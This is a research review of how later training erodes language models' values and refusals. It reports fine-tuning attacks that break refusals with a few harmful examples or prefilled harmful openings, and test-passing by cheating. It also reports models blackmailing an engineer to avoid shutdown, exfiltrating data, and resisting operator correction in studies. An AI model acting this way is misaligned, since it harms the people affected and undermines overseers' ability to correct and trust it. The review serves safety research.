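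Their safety examples came from a public dataset, whereas Alssum and colleagues replayed some of the data that had made their model safe. If that explains the difference, a small share of replayed examples may work only for those who have the original data. This is a guess, because the learning rate was also four times as high as in Alssum and colleagues' experiments and the safety measure was broader.

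Guo, Wu and Yiu got much better results by combining several protections and replaying only when necessary. Their system avoids changing the weights in directions that matter for safety, and penalizes changes in the model's outputs on safety prompts. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, the system trains on safety examples for another 200 steps. The safety score was 85.2 after three subjects and 81.6 after five. These tests triggered extra training after only three of 15 subjects, and added 1.5 points to the score.

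A monitor like this reduces the work of rehearsal, but its success depends on the test that triggers rehearsal, and the test used here counts only refusals.

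## How far an update moves the model, and who wrote the training data

*RL's Razor* reports a measure that operators could use to predict forgetting fairly well from the new training alone, without testing any old behaviour. It compares the updated model's answers on the new task with those the original model would have given. The further the answers had moved, the more of its other skills the model had lost. Reinforcement learning moved the answers less than supervised fine-tuning did, and caused less forgetting.

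### Measuring the distance

The measure is KL divergence. If P(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and Q(y) is the updated model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers of P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

The result is zero if the two models behave identically. It grows when the updated model rarely gives answers that the original gave often. Swapping P and Q gives a different number.

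Suppose a programming task has three possible answers. A fails the tests, while B and C both pass. The table shows an original model and two updated ones:

| Answer | Passes? | Original | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 72% | 5% |
| C | Yes | 10% | 18% | 85% |
| KL divergence from the original | | 0 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

For update 1, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.72) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.18), or 0.805 − 0.235 − 0.059. Both updated models pass 90% of the time, so a test of the new skill could not distinguish them. But after update 1, B is still four times as likely as C, as it was in the original model, while after update 2, C is more likely than B.

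### Why a model's own answers lead to a nearby solution

Supervised fine-tuning usually uses off-policy data, meaning answers that a person or another model wrote. If that writer always chose C, training pulls the model towards update 2.

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, which the model being trained produces itself. Suppose the original model can give three answers, A, B and C, and writes B four times as often as C. Only B and C pass the tests, and both earn the same reward, so 80% of the rewarded answers are B and 20% are C. Training on them makes A rarer and roughly preserves the ratio of B to C.

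No other distribution that always passes is closer to the original. For any such distribution Q,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P restricted to passing answers) − ln(original pass rate)

The last term is the same for every Q, so the distance is smallest when the first term is zero. That happens when Q is the original distribution with the failures removed and the rest scaled up. *RL's Razor* proves that repeating this filtering and refitting leads to the closest solution the model can represent. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models that neural networks generally don't belong to, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee how a real agent will behave.

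The method can only reinforce answers the model already gives some of the time, so a model that never wrote B or C would have nothing to learn from.

### How well the distance predicts forgetting

The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Each new task had dozens of runs with different settings. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance on unrelated tests barely changed in these runs as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

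To find out what drove the difference, the researchers used a small network that could be trained to completion many times. It had learned to recognize clothing and to label digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models.

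Other measures did worse on the digits. The size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher information, accounted for 58%, and changes in internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes something close to the first measure. At least in this network, then, movement in the answers seems to be a better warning sign than movement in the important weights.

The most convincing test separated the effect of distance from the effect of the training algorithm. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, if someone can supply answers close to the model's own.

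### A second study with a weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. Their main reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points:

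| Model and training | Instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's usual penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because its training data is on-policy.

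But they found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. GRPO moved a small Llama model by 70.6 on Countdown without any loss of other skills, while supervised training on knowledge questions moved the same model by 39.3 and lowered its scores on other skills by 34.6 points. Every method moved models much further on Countdown than on the other tasks, so mixing the tasks probably weakens the correlation. Even within a task, though, a larger KL divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. A small Qwen model moved by 3.0 and lost 14.0 points when it learned knowledge questions from its own answers. It moved by 9.2 but lost only 11.9 points when it learned them from the larger Llama's answers.

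The results for a model's own answers are the hardest to explain. In that version of supervised fine-tuning, the original model answered every question before training began, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Training on these answers caused severe forgetting, even though it should lead to the closest solution by the argument about B and C. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. A fixed set may cause forgetting because it contains only a few answers to each question, and repeated training makes the model favour those wordings.

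Chen and colleagues instead treat old knowledge and a new skill as separate peaks in the model's distribution of answers. In a simulation, training on outside data moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, while on-policy training moved the new-skill peak and left the old one mostly unchanged. On-policy training also began to damage the old peak when the target was far enough away. Neither study explains how movement on a new task disrupts an unrelated old one inside a language model.

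### Self-distillation and what the model learns towards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks do not provide. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do on-policy training from worked examples instead. It uses two copies of the model, a teacher that gets the question and an expert's example, and a student that gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

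On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without examples in its prompt and all of them with examples. The teacher's answers were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. A model trained this way on three skills in turn kept the earlier ones. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it requires a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion.

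A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher feedback or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on one coding task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite over a longer sequence of tasks in *Denser ≠ Better*. After mathematics training, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition problems and GRPO scored 44.7%. After further training on science, tool use and coding, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and to 9.9% in tool use, where the untrained model had scored 48.9%. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

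Wang and colleagues point out that on-policy data determines which text is corrected, while the teacher determines what the student is corrected towards. A teacher that has seen solution C pulls the student towards C, even when correcting text the student wrote. They prove that such a teacher's target is never closer to the original model than the nearest solution with the same success rate, and is usually further away.

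Who writes the training text may affect forgetting less than the training target does. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 training runs in which either the student or the teacher wrote the text. Switching the writer typically changed the loss of general skills by less than one point. The student and teacher started as the same model, so the experiment does not show that text from another source would be equally harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning usually learned the new task best but lost 3 to 21 points in general skills.

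### What this predicts for an agent

An agent that learns from rewards for its own attempts trains on on-policy data. If models forget values the way they forget skills, this training should incidentally erode the agent's values only mildly, and less than fine-tuning on examples that customers upload. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) preserved refusals in Alssum and colleagues' tests, which is some evidence that keeping a model close to its earlier behavior on the new task can protect values as well as skills.

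The prediction depends on where the agent's training data comes from. Records from other agents, users' corrected versions of the agent's work and articles from the internet are off-policy. The agent's own records become less on-policy as they age. An agent that works for a month and then trains repeatedly on the whole month's successes resembles the version of fine-tuning that caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Updating more often on recent work should do less incidental damage, but it leaves evaluators less time to test each update.

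A small average distance can also hide a large change on rare requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the probability that the agent refuses it falls from 99% to 1%. The KL divergence on that request is about 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average. This would go unnoticed beside the 0.51 nats that the model moved in update 1, when it learned an ordinary programming task. If the new task contains no dangerous requests, the average does not include the change.

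Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, instead measured KL divergence on prompts chosen to test safety, bias, privacy and similar behaviour. Larger shifts on these prompts often accompanied larger losses. An operator could do the same, but would again need a list of situations in which the agent's values matter. A measure based only on the new task was supposed to make that list unnecessary.

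### Refusals after reinforcement learning

Few studies have measured refusals before and after on-policy reinforcement learning, and there is even less evidence on other values. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their old tasks, but their main results average the scores on these with scores on mathematics and other skills.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, provide the most direct comparison. They gave five sets of harmful requests to Qwen models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind maintains safety. Pooling their five sets for each model gives a less reassuring result:

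| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
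| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement came entirely from the mathematics model, which complied with most harmful requests to begin with. In the other four comparisons, reinforcement learning increased harmful answers by about one to four points. The three that started from "Instruct" models matter most here, because those models had already been trained as assistants. Their losses were mild, as the theory predicts, but the largest model had the largest loss. Supervised fine-tuning damaged that model far more, though it used different training data, which may explain part of the gap.

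Other results are less favorable to reinforcement learning. Kini and colleagues compared groups of reasoning models with the assistants they came from. Under a neutral prompt, average toxicity was 17.7% for the assistants, 31.4% for the GRPO group and 41.9% for the supervised group, but the GRPO group had the largest increase in stereotyping. Each group contained different models, so the training method may not be the only cause. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that training small models with GRPO only on Countdown weakened their refusals. In Seawell and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning cut the compassion score by at least half.

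### When the nearest solution is a bad one

Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if an answer's safety is statistically independent of its reward. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour on each prompt can change separately. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so the result does not rule out incidental forgetting. But it gives a second condition for keeping a value: the reward must not favour answers that violate it.

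In the programming example, suppose A is an honest report that the agent could not solve the problem, and C passes by detecting the tests and printing the expected results. Update 1 is still the closest model that passes 90% of the time, but honest reports have fallen from 50% to 10%, and cheating has risen from 10% to 18%.

A harmful update can even be more useful to an attacker if it stays close to the original model. *Token Buncher* (2025) and *Bait* (2026) report that when the reward favours harmful answers, reinforcement learning breaks refusals more thoroughly than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, while preserving more of the model's other abilities.

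## How early and how deeply a value was trained

How much later training damages an old behaviour depends on which weights it changes, what it rehearses and how far it moves the model. The damage may also depend on how the model first learned the behaviour, and there are two opposed expectations about this. One is that further training should remove values before anything else, because developers add them last and with a tiny share of the training data. The other is that a value trained early and in many contexts should resist change, because the network's later learning builds on it.

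Each description could be true of values taught in a different way. If so, it matters which one fits the values of current agents, and whether developers who want values of the second kind know how to produce them.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

The case for thinness began with refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers took two assistants that refused nearly all harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model, and fine-tuned them for one pass through ordinary datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating:

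| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (tasks about images) | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Refusals appeared consistently more vulnerable on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, perhaps because the safety training had covered those four less well.

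Deliberate attacks needed very little data. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 88.8% for less than $0.20. On Llama 2, ten examples raised it to 50% in five training steps. The researchers concluded that safety training made relatively superficial changes to a model. Later models have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues removed most of a Llama 3.1 model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples.

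### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, worked out where the superficial change was. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model without safety training would open its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time. If safety training cuts that to one time in a thousand and changes nothing else, every harmful answer that begins with "Sure" becomes 500 times less likely. The model would do extremely well on a refusal test. But it still continues after "Sure" exactly as before, so any later training that returns "Sure" to its original probability also returns those harmful answers to theirs.

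Qi and colleagues took pretrained models with no safety training and forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had taught these models how to finish a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. The researchers also compared models before and after safety training at each position in a harmful answer, and found that the KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When they started a safety-trained model's answer with the opening of a harmful one, its rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%.

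Ordinary safety training does not train a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward cannot train it to recover from one.

Harmful fine-tuning also acts most strongly on the first tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and found the largest errors and gradients at the start of the answers. The attack success rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers suspect that shallow alignment also explains the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, though this experiment doesn't test that.

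Developers can train refusals to go deeper. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which often made the models more robust to attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning did between the 20th and the 100th token, averaged over three models.

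A model with shallow refusals can still recognize harm well past the first few words of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers by inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The model's activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer the longer the answer had run. The model recognized the harm throughout, but this had little effect on what it wrote.

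This explanation fits refusals better than other values. A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase, and the Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the tests. An agent that honestly reports its failed tests has no such phrase, and it may be hundreds of tokens into a report before it decides whether to disclose them. Honesty could still be fragile, but for a different reason.

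### Reversion to pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason that would apply to any behaviour taught with little data. Its argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression, in that text a model predicts well needs fewer bits to store. Training a model on several datasets therefore amounts to finding one compression scheme for all of them. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and the scheme that saves the most bits overall favours the largest dataset.

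Now add a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, compression of the old datasets gets worse at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. They compare this with two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both, so the stiffer one stretches less:

F = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂

Here k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. In the analogy, stiffness is the size of a dataset, and stretch is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, a disturbance should move the model about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

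The theorem explains why a small dataset has less influence than a large one when capacity is limited, but it describes a model trained on the old and new data together. A deployed agent trains on them in sequence, and forgetting depends on that order. The claim that later fine-tuning drives a model back towards pretraining therefore rests on the experiments.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at several points during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training loss was lower for the later versions in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained state, because an earlier version's answers may be easier to predict.

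A second experiment, on an effect called rebound, trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as it should if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one small model with more pretraining.

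If this result generalizes, giving an agent more safety examples of the same kind could make its safety decline more steeply later. But the unsafe data directly contradicted the safe data, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate reversal than about an agent learning chemistry. For harmless data, Bach and colleagues suggest that the examples with large gradients, which did most of the damage in their tests, trigger the return to pretrained behavior.

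The elasticity argument also points to a remedy. If models revert to what they learned in pretraining, developers could put the values there.

### Teaching values from the first token

Minder and colleagues tested this remedy with Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They had another model read about 10% of the pretraining documents, split evenly by length between harmful and harmless ones. At a random point in each document, it inserted a first-person comment assessing the preceding text against a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. A special marker preceded each comment, and the same marker later opened the assistant's turn in conversations. They aimed to teach the model a character with these values alongside the other voices in its data, and then to make that character the assistant.

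The comparison between early and late teaching was unusually well controlled. The models that saw the comments throughout pretraining and those that saw them only in midtraining learned from the same tokens and had the same post-training, so timing probably explains why the early-taught models did better on the constitution test and in the moral dilemmas. Their advantage in the dilemmas grew from about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

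Early teaching improved the model's responses to the dilemmas only when post-training used answers written in the character's voice. When post-training used the original answers to the same prompts, the assistant did not take on the values the model had learned in pretraining. With answers in the character's voice, some of what the model had learned in pretraining carried over without further teaching. After every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution was removed, the early-taught model still cited those articles 21% as often as usual, while a model trained without the comments never cited them.

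Findings also differ on the best time to start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding texts about well-behaved AI only in the last 10% of base training captured most of the benefit. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests durability more directly, by measuring safety after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Models were safest when the interventions began at the start of pretraining if answers were generated with a method called SafeBeam. Starting after about 20% of pretraining worked better with standard sampling, so earlier is not always better, even for one behaviour and one later task.

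### After 60,000 chemistry examples

Minder and colleagues then trained their finished assistants on 60,000 examples from a chemistry course. The material is close to what an agent might learn on the job and is unrelated to the assistants' values.

In every model, the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests rose after the chemistry training, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models that had learned their values from the start of training were not clearly better protected. When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry data, the rate ended at about 2% in every model.

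The models' values also weakened. All the models did worse on the constitution test and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, but those taught from the start still did best on both. Replay again recovered most of the loss.

The experiment shows that the early-taught models had better values left after the chemistry training, which is what an operator cares about most. It does not establish that early values resist forgetting, because those models were already ahead before the training. If one model fell from 80 to 65 and another from 65 to 50, the first would still lead by 15 points, but both would have forgotten the same amount. Showing that early values fade more slowly would require models that start with equal scores.

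The size of the drop is also uncertain because the researchers scored the models differently after the chemistry training. The models could no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so the researchers began the answer for them before comparing the probabilities of the options.

The difference between values and refusals is better established, because it appeared in other tests of the same models. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, or changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn, refusals broke down in every model, most of all in those trained with reflections. Changing the marker barely affected value scores, and the early-taught models stayed ahead even without the refusal direction. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from zero made refusals much more robust, with most of the benefit coming from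 the first 5%, but hardly changed value scores.

Refusals in these models seem to depend on a narrow mechanism that is created in post-training and easily disrupted by later training, while the values draw on something broader. Part of this difference may come from how the two are measured, because the value tests compare the probabilities of listed options, while the attack tests usually count an attack as successful if one answer out of five is harmful.

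The model now helps with many openly harmful requests, which an operator would miss by asking only about values. But an operator who tracked only refusals would conclude that the chemistry training had destroyed the model's alignment.

### Washing out a trained behaviour

de la Fuente and Conmy measured how quickly a trained behaviour disappears, rather than how much of it is left. They worked with Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues published in May 2026. It first trains a model on synthetic documents about a specification of how it should behave, and then fine-tunes it on answers that follow the specification. In this case, the specification was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make Qwen3-32B less inclined to protect its own interests. The researchers tested it in fictional agent scenarios that gave it a chance to cause someone's death or to smuggle out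 data, and averaged the two rates of misconduct.

They compared a version that had gone through both midtraining and fine-tuning with one that had only been fine-tuned. They then trained both on generic harmless instructions with answers written by Qwen itself. Misconduct in both rose back towards the original model's level, which they call wash-out. At worst, the version without midtraining lost 88% of its improvement and the midtrained version lost 39%. If alignment training had cut the misconduct rate from 42% to 12%, these losses would bring it back to about 38% without midtraining and 24% with it.

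The models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, recovered during the same training. Someone who measured only capability would have thought the extra training was repairing the model.

This is direct evidence that earlier teaching slows wash-out, but it comes from a single run of each version. The midtrained model also received more alignment training overall, so the documents may have helped by adding more teaching rather than by coming earlier. In a separate measurement before wash-out, its advantage came entirely from smuggling data, which fell from 20% to 0%. Its rate in the scenarios involving a death was higher, at 8.7% against 4.7%. Midtraining also does not guarantee durability, since the compassion that Seawell and colleagues' model learned in midtraining faded after helpfulness training.

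A second experiment shows how much depends on order. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen on 9,963 alignment examples, which harmed its science score because another model had written the answers. They tried to prevent this with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic instructions:

| Training | GPQA score | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Alignment examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
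| Alignment examples mixed with Qwen's answers | 69% | 4% |
| Alignment examples, then Qwen's answers | 71% | 41% |

The mixture kept both the skill and the new behaviour. Adding Qwen's answers afterwards restored the skill but almost completely undid the behaviour. The last row comes from a separate run, so the exact size of the difference is unreliable, but its direction matches McCloskey and Cohen's result with sums.

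The result also shows that a model's own answers are not always safe training data. The original Qwen wrote the generic answers before it had any alignment training. They were close to the model's earlier behavior, so training on them pulled it back to that behavior. An agent that retrains on records from before its latest value training could undo that training in the same way.

### Early values and reinforcement learning

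*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a form of reversion that needs no further training. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's researchers now think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar agent task the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave in stories. The models misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

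The researchers therefore tried to change what the model would fall back on. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary conversations. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. They then ran reinforcement learning on small models with and without this training. The benefit of the documents lasted through the run, and alignment improved further.

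That is encouraging for agents that learn from rewards, but the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to teach harmlessness, so they reinforced the values they were supposed to put at risk. The researchers say they do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test in which later training did less to reinforce good behavior. OpenAI trained two copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios, with AIs behaving well in one copy's scenarios and badly in the other's. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

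On multiple-choice questions close to the scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations and agent tasks, the differences between copies trained on good and bad stories mostly vanished, and the copy trained on stories about misbehaving AIs sometimes scored higher. Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, so reasoning training did not weaken good values on those tests. The earlier training made little difference there, either because the other copies caught up or because the stories had never affected that kind of behaviour.

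The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's documents described the character the model would play, and later training reinforced that character. OpenAI's stories were about other AIs, and nothing in later training indicated that the model should resemble them. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this connection matters, because the values they taught early had much less effect when post-training did not match. Anthropic's models still have a gap of this kind, since they answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

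### Values that nothing opposed

A value may seem stable largely because later training never challenges it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested topics like immigration and abortion. A judge classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. These stances are opinions rather than the safety values developers usually aim for, but they can be tracked in the same way.

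Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 points more likely to be neutral about immigration, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca, which, like WildChat, was not designed to teach opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning, the next stage, did little to change the values set by fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a similar finding for the safety properties of Google's Gemini. But not every shift in Bhatia and colleagues' study was minimal. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with the PPO algorithm and by 27 with SimPO.

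The researchers traced most of the stability to the data. In standard preference datasets, the better and worse answers differ mainly in style and express nearly the same values. So they built a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position. On this dataset, the choice of algorithm mattered. PPO, which penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, still left the immigration stance almost unchanged. DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway towards it.

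The stances from fine-tuning came late, after trillions of tokens of pretraining, and they survived the next stage because it rarely trained against them. So a model doesn't always forget its most recent training first. An agent's values might similarly seem deeply trained through months of neutral work, then shift within days when a new job rewards something else.

### What makes a value last

The thin-layer expectation describes refusals well. Training on harmless data weakened refusals in models from both 2023 and 2026, including models trained on reflections about their values from the start. Starting earlier did not solve the weakening, but a small amount of replay did.

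Late training can go deep if there is enough of it or if it teaches the right thing, so lateness alone doesn't explain why a behaviour is shallow. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned it on harmful data. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the same model without the reinforcement learning. On questions about alignment, it fell by 0.07 instead of 0.46. The protection was much weaker on health, the subject of the harmful data, so the reinforcement learning mainly stopped the harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning of other kinds might also have entrenched the model's behaviour.

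What the training teaches can also matter more than its timing. Kutasov and colleagues, working with models that had already been pretrained, first tried to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptations much like those in the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing their own dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test. These experiments measured how far a value spreads to new situations, not how long it lasts. But a value the model applies in many contexts should be harder for one narrow kind of work to erase.

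Values may also support one another. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more robust to adversarial pressure when the values they had learned together had similar internal representations. The result is a correlation and does not cover months of further learning, but it suggests a coherent set of values could last longer than a list of unrelated rules.

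As expected, values trained early lasted in Minder and colleagues' small models, judging by where the models ended up. Whether early values also fade more slowly is less certain, because the best evidence is one pair of wash-out curves. An agent taught its values early should therefore keep better values through unrelated work than one taught them at the end, though its refusals should still need rehearsal.

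Durability is a disadvantage if the value is wrong. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes models whose trained behaviour was fragile under some kinds of fine-tuning but, in particular decisions, resisted legitimate instructions from the operator. Further fine-tuning with LoRA did not reliably reduce this resistance, and under some conditions increased it. Developers who teach a value from the start of pretraining may find a mistake in it only after release, and early training is meant to make the value withstand the cheapest methods of correcting it.

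## Whether a lost value is erased or only hidden

Minder and colleagues' models complied with far more harmful requests after their chemistry training, but we can't tell from this increase alone whether the training erased their tendency to refuse or only hid it. A model's score can drop from perfect to zero because a wrong answer has become slightly more probable than the right one, even though its weights still hold everything it learned about the right one.

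The usual explanation of catastrophic forgetting is that new training overwrites the weights that held the old information. This happens in the two-weight example, where a ends at 0 and nothing in the network records that it was once 1. In a large network, new training might instead leave the old information in place but disrupt the model's access to it.

A little retraining should show whether a lost value was erased or only hidden. A hidden value should return broadly, even in situations the retraining didn't cover, while an erased value should return only in the retrained cases.

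### Relearning and reading activations

Deep networks also show savings, the fast relearning of a forgotten task. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that learned visual tasks one after another and practised the earlier ones at each stage. The network forgot less of the first task at each stage, and almost nothing by the last few. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

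Researchers can also look for a lost skill without retraining the model, by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to solve the old task from the model's internal activations. The probe often succeeds when the model's own answers are wrong. For example, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that a model that gives harmful answers may still represent the requests as harmful. But such measurements do not reliably predict a model's behavior, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found with the refusal direction.

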